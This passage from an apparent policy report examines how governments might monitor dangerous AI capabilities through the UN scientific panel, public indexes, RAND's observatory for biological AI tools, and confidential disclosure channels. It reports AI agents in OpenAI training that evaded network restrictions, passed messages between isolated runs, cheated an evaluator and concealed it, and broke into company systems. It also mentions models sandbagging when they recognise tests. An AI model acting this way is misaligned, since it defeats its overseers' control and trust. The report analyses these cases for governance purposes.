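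Their panel would leave primary research and policy proposals to others, which they believed would keep it cheap and impartial. The Global AI Observatory would do more, collecting its own incident reports and drafting model laws. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, proposed an AI observatory at the UN, and in 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, studied how the UK government could monitor AI.

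Suleyman and Schmidt expected companies to share more once there was a trusted body to report to. If a company refused full access, the panel would rely on public information. This would work reasonably well for tracking the industry as a whole, but there might be no public information about an unreleased model with a dangerous ability.

The same problem limits the comparison with climate science. Researchers in many countries can measure temperatures and greenhouse gases for themselves, but the best evidence about a frontier model usually belongs to the company that built it. AI's effects are also harder to measure and predict than those of climate change, and more entangled with national strategic interests, according to *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (2024), which Pouget, Dennis and colleagues wrote for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace,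 a Washington think tank.

### The argument for an observatory

The argument has four premises: governments cannot govern what they do not understand, the evidence exists but is scattered or secret, a legitimate body can pool it, and that body can work fast enough to be useful.

Mulgan and colleagues thought it impossible to regulate something sensibly without knowing what it was. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, made the same point in 2026, saying that "the world cannot govern what it cannot understand." He was speaking about the *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the first assessment by this new group of 40 experts.

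For some measures this is plainly right. Officials who want software companies to fix a flaw, or DNA suppliers to refuse certain orders, need to know fairly exactly what a model can do. Other measures require much less knowledge. A government can make developers pay for the damage they cause without first predicting it. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), critics of the UN panel, argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that liability for corporate misconduct already gives governments sufficient grounds to act without relying on contested claims about catastrophe.

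The panel replies, in a passage the critics quote, that liability for advanced AI raises hard questions about causation, reasonable care, and losses too large for one firm to cover. An engineered pandemic would clearly be such a loss. Liability is therefore a weak substitute for early warning about weapons, though it is a good answer to the claim that governments can do nothing until they understand AI.

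Taking the premise too seriously is also dangerous, because a government could use it as a reason to wait. The panel describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that wait for firm proof may get it too late to intervene.

The premise about evidence combines two problems. One is that evidence may be scattered, and pooling it helps with that. In its September 2026 brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the panel notes that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. For example, two unexplained break-ins in different countries might reveal a pattern only when they are compared.

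Pooling public evidence does not fill the gaps left by secret evidence. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), some laws require disclosure, but government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Developers also set their own thresholds for how dangerous a model must be before they restrict it, and nobody outside verifies them.

Some of the evidence does not exist. Studies show that AI is gradually reducing the expertise needed to develop and use engineered biological agents, but the panel says scientists still poorly understand the extent of the risk or the conditions under which someone could deliberately start a pandemic. The available test scores are also flawed. A model may have memorised the answers during training, or may recognise that it is being tested and perform worse than it could. Many tests are now too easy to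 separate a very capable model from a better one. A global archive of these scores would have the same flaws, although it might make some of them easier to notice.

### Legitimacy, speed and access

The remaining premises are that a legitimate body can pool the evidence and that it can do so quickly. Each is plausible alone, but legitimacy and speed are hard to achieve together. Pouget and colleagues examined this conflict after an expert workshop in July 2024 and concluded that no single institution could lead the world to scientific agreement on AI's risks.

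They argue that a legitimate body needs many member governments, because governments are more likely to act on findings they helped to produce. Many governments worry less about the most advanced models than about missing out on the economic benefits of AI, so the body has to cover their concerns too. Each new member and topic creates more to argue about. The IPCC, for example, typically takes five to seven years to complete a cycle, and critics have accused it of making its predictions too optimistic for the sake of political compromise.

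A small, independent group of scientists can work quickly enough to publish every year, and it can discuss uncertain forecasts that diplomats might dilute. However, governments may feel little obligation to accept its conclusions.

Peer-reviewed papers make a scientific assessment more credible, but the most current data on frontier models are proprietary. An assessment that uses company data has to protect commercial secrets and account for the possibility that companies disclose selectively.

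For dual-use capabilities, access and legitimacy conflict even more sharply than for AI in general. A company that finds a new way for its model to attack power stations has a good reason, besides profit, not to explain it to representatives of nearly 200 governments, because some of them run offensive hacking programmes and others might leak the details. An observatory's openness helps make it legitimate, but also makes it a poor place to send information hazards, or true information that is dangerous to spread.

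Pouget and colleagues suggest using trusted intermediaries between companies and scientists, and think national AI safety institutes are well placed for the role. An intermediary could collect test results and data on model use from several companies, remove sensitive details and publish combined figures. An observatory could then report, for example, that several models had passed a threshold for cyber ability. Defenders would know to hurry but would still lack the details needed to make repairs.

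To address the wider conflict, the authors propose two reports. The UN would lead a broad assessment of AI's risks and benefits over several years, with governments involved in the drafting, as they are at the IPCC. Independent academics would write a second report, at least once a year, on only the risks of advanced AI. The authors rate three possible hosts for this faster report, but stress that their ratings are only a starting point.

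| Possible host | Competence | Independence | Robustness against political disputes | Global inclusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of national AI safety institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| International Science Council | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

The institutes had technical staff and close contact with companies, but in 2024 they belonged to a small group of friendly and mostly rich countries. It was uncertain whether China would form an institute or could join their network. The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, had long published technical annual reports but could not easily include China as an equal. The International Science Council, which coordinates scientific bodies around the world, was less politically contentious, but its funding often came project by project and it might have had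 little influence over companies.

No candidate was strong on both competence and inclusiveness. This supports the case for dividing the work, but two public reports would leave the problem of secret evidence largely unsolved.

### The UN panel

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which did not follow the Carnegie plan. The Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026. They come from all five UN regional groups and serve for three years in a personal capacity. According to the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the UN neither reviews nor approves the panel's findings.

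This makes the panel more like the UN's scientific committee on atomic radiation than the IPCC. Governments supply data to that committee and comment on its drafts, but don't approve them. Pouget and colleagues had doubted that this arrangement would suit AI, arguing that radiation science is relatively stable while AI changes quickly and affects economic and security interests everywhere. They also feared that a scientist-led UN process could give too little attention to the risks of advanced AI and still fail to win governments' commitment. Tony Oweke, who had negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, described a similar tension in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. He said that governments need assessments that take account of politics, while scientists need freedom from political influence to make their assessments credible.

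The panel has at least been fast. It first met on 3 March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July. Its members held more than 60 online meetings and one three-day meeting in person. Its next annual report is due to inform a UN meeting in May 2027, and the panel can publish thematic briefs before then.

Its fullest treatment of a dual-use capability is a box on cyberattack, which takes up about two of the document's 58 pages. According to the box, Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD and a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing program. Automated tools had run the faulty part of FFmpeg five million times without detecting the flaw. The model also turned publicly known flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, into reliable ways for an ordinary user to take full control of a machine.

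The panel included results from CyberGym, a test in which an AI agent has to reproduce known vulnerabilities in real software. The best new models succeeded on 83.1 percent of its 1,507 tasks, compared with 66.6 percent for the previous generation and 22.6 percent a year earlier. The panel also reported that Firefox's developers fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, up from an average of roughly 20 to 30 a month in 2025. It calls this a 1,000 percent surge, but 423 is about 14 to 21 times the 2025 average. The error is harmless, though it suggests that the authors had little time for checking.

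The panel reported these striking results secondhand, citing Anthropic's announcement of 7 April and a May article by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, for the main discoveries. By the time the panel's report came out, the announcement was 12 weeks old and Anthropic's staff had been using the model for 18 weeks. Governments with good contacts in the industry learned nothing from the box that could have helped them prepare.

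Other governments may have gained more. The panel cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. It adds that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. Such countries can benefit from a free, reasonably independent summary even if it arrives three months late.

The panel covers biology and chemistry in much less detail. It lists the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies by non-state actors as a gap in the evidence, without reporting test results for particular models. RAND's observatory for biological AI tools is more specialised. The General Assembly restricted the panel to non-military matters, and the panel concludes that it cannot examine chemical and biological misuse where it concerns the military domain. A state weapons programme would therefore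 be outside the panel's mandate even if it used the same civilian model as a terrorist group.

The panel's first thematic brief, published on 21 September 2026, examined one case more closely. Between May and July, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got past network restrictions and exchanged messages between runs that were supposed to stay separate. They cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No human directed the individual steps.

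For its evidence, the panel used what OpenAI and Hugging Face had disclosed, METR's independent investigation of the case, and other research. The brief came out roughly two to four months after the events, which is very quick for an international scientific body, and METR's investigation was a better source than the companies' own accounts. But the panel again depended on others to investigate and on the companies to disclose.

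Tucker and colleagues object that the panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as a mysterious failure of the model. In their view, OpenAI gave its agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways to reach it and left the rules weak, so harmful shortcuts were predictable. They think the brief overemphasises technical fixes and describes the agents in misleadingly human terms. They also criticise the panel as opaque.

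The criticism of the language is partly fair, but the panel's press release does address the company's part, calling neglect of basic cybersecurity "the default interpretation and immediate lesson". The dispute also matters less for monitoring dual-use capabilities than for assigning blame. Whether the agents had acquired goals of their own or were following a badly designed task, they broke into real systems, and a criminal could use the same skill.

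### Other public monitors

The International AI Safety Report comes closest to the independent annual report that Pouget and colleagues wanted. The British government launched it at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 with the support of 28 countries and the EU. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, led the first edition and had full editorial control. The writers used only published sources and could not include classified or proprietary data.

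The second edition of the International AI Safety Report appeared in February 2026 with the support of more than 30 nations. Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks* lists biological weapons and cyberattacks among the report's main concerns. According to the Australian Government's *International AI safety report 2026*, independent experts wrote the report and made no specific policy recommendations.

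The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes a UK AISI finding that models could complete apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks 50 percent of the time, up from 10 percent in early 2024, according to a summary by BISI, a London think tank. This is better evidence than a company's announcement because a government body ran the tests. But the report was published in February and could describe little beyond the models of 2025. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview later that month. An annual report can therefore be out of date within weeks, even if it shows that cyber ability is rising quickly.

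The Safety Report and the UN panel also overlap. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel, which cites the Safety Report for several of its claims about testing and risk. Such coordination saves effort, and Pouget and colleagues recommended that the two processes share experts. But agreement between the two reports should not count as two independent confirmations.

The OECD does other parts of the job that Mulgan and colleagues had in mind. Its AI Policy Observatory tracks how governments apply the OECD's AI principles and maintains a database of AI incidents, compiled largely from news reports. The database could include an AI-assisted cyberattack soon after journalists reported it, but it would miss dangerous capabilities that nobody had used or whose victims had kept quiet. The OECD has also worked on a reporting framework through which frontier companies describe how they follow the G7's voluntary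 code of conduct. This could bring in information from inside companies, but they would still decide how much to reveal.

Mulgan and colleagues suggested that an observatory could build on Stanford University's AI Index, an annual collection of statistics. The UN panel used the Index's 2026 edition to show how concentrated AI development had become. American institutions produced 59 notable models in 2025, compared with 35 from China and 13 from the rest of the world, and 91 percent of notable models came from the private sector. By July 2026, the models counted were between six and eighteen months old. The counts help a government decide which countries and companies to watch, but they do not show which models could help an attacker.

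Epoch AI keeps more up-to-date data on models, computing power and test results. Its Capabilities Index combines roughly 40 benchmarks into one scale. In a chart that the UN panel reproduced, the best score rose by 8.1 points a year before April 2024 and by 15.3 points a year afterwards. In August 2026, Epoch found no recent acceleration, which is consistent with the chart because the pace changed in 2024. The index measures general ability, so averaging could hide a sudden gain in hacking or virology.

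Epoch has also examined a dual-use capability directly. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, published in June 2026, reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. The review is more useful to a government than the UN panel's box, which mostly repeats the developers' results, because it separates the skill that had clearly improved from the one that might not have. It came about two months after Anthropic's announcement, and Epoch could not have started much earlier because the company and its partners had to publish evidence first.

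## An observatory for biological AI tools

The general observatories cover biology thinly, and they do not follow the scattered research groups that build many of the tools biosecurity specialists worry about. RAND, an American research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, have done the most to fill this gap. In September 2025 they published the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, which rated 57 tools by their potential for misuse. RAND is now developing a permanent successor, the Risk Index Observatory (RIO).

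### Why general monitoring misses these tools

*How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, a CLTR policy paper by Smith, Rose and colleagues, describes biological AI tools as narrow but highly capable systems that learn from biological data. Such a tool might predict a protein's shape or propose a new protein for a drug. It usually produces a sequence, a structure or a score, which a trained scientist must interpret.

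Small biological tools can fall far below the compute thresholds in law, and GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* calls it an open question how well compute tracks their risk. The paper also notes that only a handful of companies build the leading language models, whereas a fairly large number of research groups in many jurisdictions build biological tools. A government can call a meeting of those companies, but it may not know which research groups build biological tools, and self-regulation is less likely to work among them.

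Safety methods developed for chatbots also work poorly for biological tools. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a RAND Europe presentation, points out that existing frameworks rely on content filters and models that refuse harmful requests. A tool that takes in one protein sequence and returns another has no conversation in which to refuse a request, and the same input could come from a vaccine project or a weapons project. Red-teaming, in which testers try to get unacceptable answers from a model, is harder too. A tester can recognise a chatbot's bad advice by reading it, but may need a laboratory to find out whether a new protein is harmful, and making the protein could be dangerous.

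Few developers of these tools check for misuse. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, published in April 2026, found that only 2.5 percent of the models in the database had a documented risk assessment. About 95 percent of the frontier language models had safeguards, compared with 1.4 percent of the biological models that are not language models.

The law leaves a similar gap. *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* (Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues, 2026) reviews 18 American and British laws, policies and guidance documents that might apply to protein design tools. It finds none with an enforceable check on an AI-generated design before someone makes physical material from it. The closest American documents cover orders for synthetic DNA, which come after the design stage and which some users never place. The authors wrote the paper for a hackathon, without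 independent legal review, so its legal findings are preliminary. They also found that a general database of AI models listed only the original version of one family of protein design tools, while a specialised database listed at least three later ones, so a government that relied on the general database would miss the newer versions.

### How RAND and CLTR rated the tools

The Index team first divided the field into eight categories: viral vector design, protein engineering, small biomolecule design, genetic modification and genome design, pathogen property prediction, immune system modelling and vaccine design, host–pathogen interaction prediction, and experimental design and automation. A literature search produced 890 tools, experts suggested another 196, and a targeted search added 45, for a total of 1,131. (A review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial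 intelligence and biosecurity*, gives the Index's total as 1,107. The difference does not affect the ratings.)

The team then picked out 367 tools that might have frontier capabilities and narrowed them to a "minimal set" of 57 for full assessment. It chose the 57 to cover a range of tasks, technical designs and capabilities relevant to misuse.

Each of the 57 tools received a composite score with two parts. The first reflected what the tool could do for someone with harmful aims, and the second reflected how mature and easy to obtain it was. A powerful tool that barely works, or that its developer shares with only a few researchers, is less urgent than one that anyone can download and run today.

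| Rating | Number of tools | Share of the 57 | Recommended response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 13 | 23 percent | Action |
| Amber | 15 | 26 percent | Consider action, after a case-by-case follow-up |
| Neither | 29 | 51 percent | No immediate action |

Protein engineering had the most tools in need of immediate action. Eight of the 13 Red tools (61.5 percent) were fully open source, so their developers could not recall them. Chan and colleagues report that 82.5 percent of all 57 tools had at least one open-source component.

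The team also found that developers had released almost as many tools in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined, and that most of the 57 were less than 18 months old at the time of the research. A one-off index would therefore soon be out of date. The tools on the full list came from 76 countries, and the 57 came from 24, so no single government could oversee all of the developers.

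### Limits of expert scoring

The team selected the 57 tools for their advanced capabilities and their variety, so the 23 percent figure cannot be used to estimate the share of Red tools among the other 1,074. Applying it to the whole list would give an unsupported estimate of about 260 Red tools.

Because availability counts towards the score, an open tool is more likely to be rated Red than an equally capable closed one. The 61.5 percent figure for open-source tools therefore does not establish that developers of dangerous tools are especially careless. Chan and colleagues also report the Index team's more useful finding that a tool's misuse-relevant capabilities did not correlate with its accessibility. If developers were holding back their most dangerous tools, those tools should have been harder to get. With only 57 tools, the team could have missed a weak relationship, but it found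 no sign of widespread caution.

The second International AI Safety Report cites both figures, and its predecessor's October 2025 update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), reproduces the Index's chart of the growing number of tools. Both figures rest on one team's judgement of 57 tools, so their repetition in other reports is not independent confirmation.

Zakaria recommends urgent evaluations and red-teaming of the priority tools, which suggests that the ratings work best as a guide to what to test first. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, supports this order of work, suggesting that governments might do better to start with risk assessments drawn from the literature and voluntary guidelines than with restrictions on access.

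Experts can also share blind spots. Del Castello and Willis (2025), in *Assessing the Impacts of Technology Maturity and Diffusion*, tried out a related RAND method for judging how maturing technologies affect the risk of biological attack, and recommended consulting a broader variety of experts. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) makes the more basic criticism that work in this area judges capabilities in the abstract. It reports no known case of such a tool being used to cause real-world harm, and calls for research on the whole chain from design to deployment and on what each tool adds to what people can already do without it. By that standard, a Red rating is a reason for concern about a tool but a weak basis for estimating the probability of an attack.

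Scoring tools one at a time may also understate the danger. According to *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, general AI agents can already select and run several biological tools, which may reduce the expertise a user needs. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Richard Moulange of CLTR, who co-wrote the Index, expects people to send biological questions to agents that use a suite of narrow tools and explain the results in ordinary language. A tool that was safe in practice because few people could operate it might then deserve a higher risk rating, even if its developer had not changed it. SecureBio, an American non-profit, has developed a test of how well language models and agents use biological models in a dual-use protein design task. Results from such tests would help an observatory decide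 when to rate old tools again.

Closed tools, like unreleased general models, are hard to assess from outside. Limiting access may create this problem even when it prevents some misuse, according to NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026). An observatory would then know least about the tools whose developers restrict access most, whether out of caution or for commercial reasons.

### The Risk Index Observatory

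RAND describes existing assessments, including its own, as mostly static. Its project page, *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, presents RIO as a continuously updated platform that would find new tools, rate them and warn governments about the riskiest. RAND "is developing" the observatory and describes nearly all of its functions in the future tense. Only the method and the first set of ratings, which come from the Index, are finished.

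Other organisations already do some related work. Epoch AI runs a database of biological models, and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre has a dataset of 480 such models, according to its *Biological AI models* (2026). NTI publishes periodic forecasts, and interviewed or consulted 21 experts in late 2025 for one that looks three years ahead. RAND aims to combine a regular census with misuse ratings, which no dedicated global body does.

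The planned process starts with automated web searches, which RAND says will "eventually" detect new tools almost as soon as they appear. The searches would save a lot of labour, but experts supplied about one in six of the tools in the Index, which suggests that searches should not be used alone.

A language model specialised in the subject would next read the technical descriptions of the new tools and help to sort them by risk. How well this works depends heavily on what developers write. A research group that built a tool to improve vaccines may describe only that purpose, even if the tool could also be used to undermine them. A developer who wanted to avoid attention could word the description to hide the risk.

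Human experts would assess the capabilities, accessibility and potential for misuse of the tools given priority in triage. RAND also plans to look for groups of tools, sectors or regions that deserve closer attention. A public website would carry summaries and charts, while trusted government users would see detailed assessments and receive early alerts.

The other main product is a calculator for developers. They would enter a tool's characteristics and release plans, and the calculator would estimate its risk and suggest voluntary safeguards. RAND stresses that the result will not be a safety certificate. The calculator has a large advantage over the ratings because developers can use it before release, while they can still withhold the weights. It could be especially useful to a small university group with no biosecurity staff. But it would depend on honest answers, and the developers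 who most need it may not use it.

### A worked example of screening

Dangerous tools are probably rare, which makes triage harder than it looks. The numbers in this example are invented and do not describe RIO's performance. Suppose that 20 of 2,000 new tools are dangerous, and that an automated screen catches 90 percent of the dangerous tools but wrongly flags 5 percent of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
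|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous tools | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless tools | 99 | 1,881 | 1,980 |
| Total | 117 | 1,883 | 2,000 |

Only 18 of the 117 flags, about 15 percent, are on dangerous tools. The screen is fairly accurate on each tool, but harmless tools outnumber dangerous ones 99 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces most of the flags. The assumption that 1 percent of tools are dangerous is plausible, since the Index team identified 13 Red tools on a list of 1,131, or 1.1 percent. This is a minimum because the team fully assessed only 57.

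Experts would have to examine all 117 flagged tools, about twice as many as the Index team assessed in full. If each assessment took one expert five working days, the total would be 585 days, or more than two and a half years for one person. Experts would spend about 495 of those days on harmless tools. Having two experts score each tool independently would make the ratings more reliable but double the working time.

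A short second screening would cut the work to roughly 250 days if an expert spent half a day on each flagged tool and could dismiss four-fifths of the false alarms without dismissing a dangerous tool. About 38 tools would then remain for full assessment. One or two full-time specialists could do all of this work, provided the observatory could find people who understand both the biology and the software and could pay them every year.

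A better screen would reduce the workload only if it produced fewer false alarms. If it wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless tools instead of 5 percent, there would be about 20 false alarms and nearly half of all flags would be real. If it still wrongly flagged 5 percent but caught every dangerous tool instead of 90 percent, only 17 percent of flags would be real. A screen that flags fewer harmless tools usually misses more dangerous ones too, so saving staff time would raise the risk of overlooking something serious.

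The two missed tools are harder to deal with because nobody has a reason to look at them. If the staff checked 100 unflagged tools at random, they would have only about a 10 percent chance of finding either one. They could instead test the screen on tools that experts have already rated, but the Index has only 13 Red examples. If the screen caught 12 of the 13, its detection rate would appear to be 92 percent but could plausibly be as low as 64 percent.

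If RIO alerted governments to every flag immediately, about five out of six alerts would be false, and officials would soon learn to ignore them. Expert review would make the alerts much more reliable, but people could download an open tool while it awaited review. A sensible compromise might be to review the most accessible tools first, since delay does the most harm there.

### Information hazards of a published list

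A public list of the most dangerous biological AI tools would help people with harmful aims choose which ones to use. Most of the tools are already described in the scientific literature, but the ranking would be new information. A credible rating by specialists would save these people from sorting through more than a thousand tools themselves. It would help less skilled groups more than state weapons programmes with their own scientists, which would gain little from it.

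RAND and CLTR did not name the 57 tools in the Index, which Manlangit and colleagues interpret as a deliberate precaution. This made it harder for them to check which laws and policies covered the rated tools. They built a substitute list from Epoch AI's data, with 42 American and 11 British protein engineering models, but could not tell how closely it matched the Index. Some influential tools were missing from the data, and others were in a category they had not searched. They then withheld their own most sensitive data, also as a precaution, so the next group of researchers will face the same obstacle.

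RAND's approach for RIO is tiered access, with summaries for the public and details for trusted governments. Scientific publishing offers some precedent. Tessa and Anemone (2025), in the biosecurity newsletter *GCBR Organization Updates, October 2025*, report on a paper about DNA-order screening software, which needed patches before it could reliably detect AI-designed proteins. The paper led to the first formal endorsement by a leading journal of tiered access to hazardous data. At RAND, Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues have proposed guidelines for deciding what biosecurity researchers should disclose, in *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*.

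Tiered access seems right for the names and detailed ratings of the most dangerous tools, but it prevents outside scientists from challenging those ratings. If RAND's experts overrated a harmless tool, its developer might lose funding or partners without knowing why. The specialists best able to notice that a dangerous tool had been underrated might work at a university without access. Developers also work in dozens of countries, and any rule about which governments to trust will leave some governments without information about tools built on their own territory.

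The public products could also reveal some of the information that the gated ones protect. A chart that shows one Red tool in a small category from a small country nearly identifies the tool. Users could also enter the published characteristics of existing tools into the calculator and perhaps reconstruct their ratings. RAND could reduce this risk by giving only broad results and limiting repeated use, but vaguer results would also be less helpful to honest developers.

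Outsiders could check some of the ratings without a public list. RAND could have a few vetted researchers from other institutions re-rate a random sample of tools, then publish how often they agreed with the original experts. It could also tell each developer in confidence how its own tool scored and hear objections. Neither step would give the ranking to people who might misuse the tools, and the second would inform the developers, who are best placed to add safeguards to the next version.

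## Confidential disclosure of capabilities to a coordinator

A confidential channel could deliver details too dangerous for a public observatory only to people who can act on them. Cybersecurity specialists have used such channels for decades, and the researchers who interviewed 66 experts about dual-use capabilities proposed one for AI in 2024.

### Coordinated vulnerability disclosure

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, someone who finds a flaw in a program reports it privately to the vendor or to a coordinator, who checks it and alerts every vendor whose products contain it. Everyone keeps the flaw secret for a limited period, usually a few months, while the vendors write a patch. The coordinator then publishes an advisory, and the finder may publish too. This is a compromise between publishing the flaw at once, which alerts attackers before anyone can fix it, and telling only the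 vendor, which may then do nothing.

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has coordinated disclosures since 1988. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes coordinated disclosure as the result of a long struggle between researchers and vendors. Because the secrecy has a time limit, vendors can't suppress a finding indefinitely, and slow ones have a reason to act faster.

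AI had no such system in 2024. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) criticised the reporting of algorithmic flaws as largely ad hoc and called for a version of the practice suited to machine learning. It focused mainly on models that behave in ways their makers did not intend. Coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities, the scheme based on the 66 interviews, also covers models that work exactly as intended.

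### From finder to defender

In the scheme, a finder discovers a dangerous capability and reports it to a coordinator. The finder may be an independent researcher or may work for the developer, a government or a firm that tests models under contract. The coordinator sorts the reports and sends the serious ones to defenders. These include government agencies, AI companies, and others who can reduce the danger, such as cloud providers and companies that synthesise DNA. A company that already knows the right official could still call that person directly.

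The researchers found four gaps in the American system of 2024:

- **Evaluation.** Tests for dangerous capabilities were unreliable, and experts did not agree on which capabilities counted as dangerous. A test written for one company's model often did not work on another's.
- **Reporting.** Finders had several reasons to keep quiet, and the government had no clear place to receive voluntary reports.
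- **Coordination.** The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, received the reports that Executive Order 14110 required. It had neither the task nor the resources to distribute them across government.
- **Defence.** No agency clearly owned some of the newer risks, such as models that deceive people or act autonomously.

The scheme would help most with reporting and coordination. For defence, each kind of risk would have a working group led by an agency that knows the field. CISA would lead on cyberattack and the Department of Health and Human Services on biological weapons, while the coordinator would handle any risk with no obvious lead agency. The researchers recommend more money for government testing but otherwise assume that good evaluations exist and will improve. This is a large assumption, because a capability can be reported only after someone has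 found it.

In a companion memo for the Federation of American Scientists, *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee (2024) asked Congress to create the coordinating office and require large developers to report to it. They warned that a new administration might overturn the existing reporting requirement. About seven months later, President Trump rescinded the order that imposed it.

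### What a report contains and who sorts it

A report would name the developer and the model and state how sensitive the information is. It would describe every dual-use evaluation of the model and its results, the safeguards in place or planned, and the computing power used in training. It would leave out the model's architecture, its training data, and the methods used to train and fine-tune it, since competitors or spies could use these to build a similar model.

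Companies are more willing to report a capability if they can leave out the methods, but a coordinator who does not know how a company produced a capability will struggle to judge how soon someone else could reproduce it. The figure for training compute gives only a rough idea.

The coordinator would first check what kind of risk the report concerns and send it to the right working group. To judge urgency, the researchers suggest adapting a system that CISA uses for software flaws. It considers factors such as how easily an attacker could automate the exploit and how badly the public could suffer, and produces a decision such as "track", "attend" or "act" instead of a score out of ten. Users of an AI version would have to agree on what its categories mean, because one official might take "high" impact to mean 10 expected deaths and another 1,000. Threats of hundreds of deaths or more would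 go to the President and the National Security Council.

Kraprayoon and colleagues estimated that an office with 15 staff and $8 million a year could handle between 100 and 1,000 reports annually. Its budget would come to $80,000 per report at 100 reports and $8,000 at 1,000. With 1,000 reports, each would get less than four working days of one person's time, even if all 15 staff did nothing but process reports. The estimate assumes that most early reports would come from the five to ten companies with the most advanced models.

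The researchers considered four homes for the office.

| Possible home | Main advantages | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| BIS | Already received reports in 2024; knows AI hardware from export controls | Shared little information with other agencies |
| US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI | Expertise in AI safety; belongs to NIST, which is not a regulator, so companies may be more candid | Uncertain funding |
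| CISA | Runs information sharing on cyber threats; its parent department also deals with chemical and biological threats | Less specialised in AI |
| Department of Energy's technology office | Access to classified test facilities and nuclear experts | Much smaller than the alternatives |

Kraprayoon and colleagues chose BIS as the coordinator. That made sense while BIS was receiving the mandatory reports, but CAISI now looks like the better choice because it has testing agreements with several developers.

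An organisation outside government, such as CERT/CC's parent institute, could also act as the coordinator. It could start without a new law and might hire more easily, but the researchers preferred a government office because the information bears on national security and needs very strong protection.

### The cyber scenario

The researchers illustrated the scheme with an invented case. A leading AI company is partway through training a model when its own evaluation shows a leap in ability. The model can now find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure without human help. A state or a criminal group could steal the model, or develop something similar, and use it against the United States and other countries.

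The company reports the result directly to the government coordinator, which passes it to CISA, the head of the cyber working group. CISA's own evaluators check the result and find it alarming, so the agency alerts the National Security Council. Meanwhile, the company tightens security around the model and limits how it will be deployed.

Over the longer term, the agencies responsible for sectors such as energy work with the company to search for flaws across critical infrastructure using the model, and operators patch what it finds. Policymakers also require American developers to protect their models better against theft. Within a year, far fewer cyberattacks on infrastructure succeed. When an adversary later develops a model with similar abilities and uses it to attack, the attack achieves very little because most of the serious flaws are gone.

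The technical part of the scenario was a good forecast, as Claude Mythos Preview showed less than two years later. The institutional part was more optimistic, since CISA reportedly still had no access to that model two weeks after its announcement. The timing may be optimistic too, because defenders get a year in the scenario, while the Institute for Progress estimated in 2026 that Chinese and open-weight models were only about eight months behind the American frontier.

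### Where the comparison with software breaks down

A software vendor can usually patch a flaw, but an AI developer often cannot remove a capability so easily. Skill at exploiting software comes largely from general skill at coding and reasoning, so removing it could make the model much less useful to honest programmers. The developer can add safeguards, but people keep finding ways around them, called jailbreaks. Even a perfect safeguard would prevent misuse of only one company's model, and other companies may soon build models with the same ability.

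Much of the work of defending against a dangerous capability falls to organisations that did not build the model, such as power companies, hospitals and DNA suppliers. There may be thousands of them, and each one the coordinator tells could leak the information. It is also unclear when the secrecy should end. Software researchers can publish once a flaw is patched, but defences against a capability may improve gradually for years.

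Several of the experts interviewed feared that small improvements in capabilities could add up to a serious danger without any one of them causing alarm. They expected that governments would eventually need to monitor capabilities continuously as well as receive reports of sudden jumps.

Confirming a capability can be harder than confirming a software flaw. A tester can confirm a flaw by running an exploit on a spare computer, but fully proving that a model can design a controlled substance may require making the substance, which could itself be a crime.

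Jailbreaks resemble software flaws more closely than capabilities do, because a developer who learns of a jailbreak can usually block it. In practice, jailbreaks and capabilities overlap, since a researcher may need a jailbreak to discover what a model can do. An advantage of reporting capabilities is that defenders can sometimes use them, as they do in the cyber scenario, whereas a software flaw is of little use to defenders.

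### Finding and reporting a capability

The case for a confidential channel has five premises:

1. Someone finds the capability before adversaries know of it.
2. The finder reports it.
3. The coordinator judges it correctly.
4. The channel does not leak.
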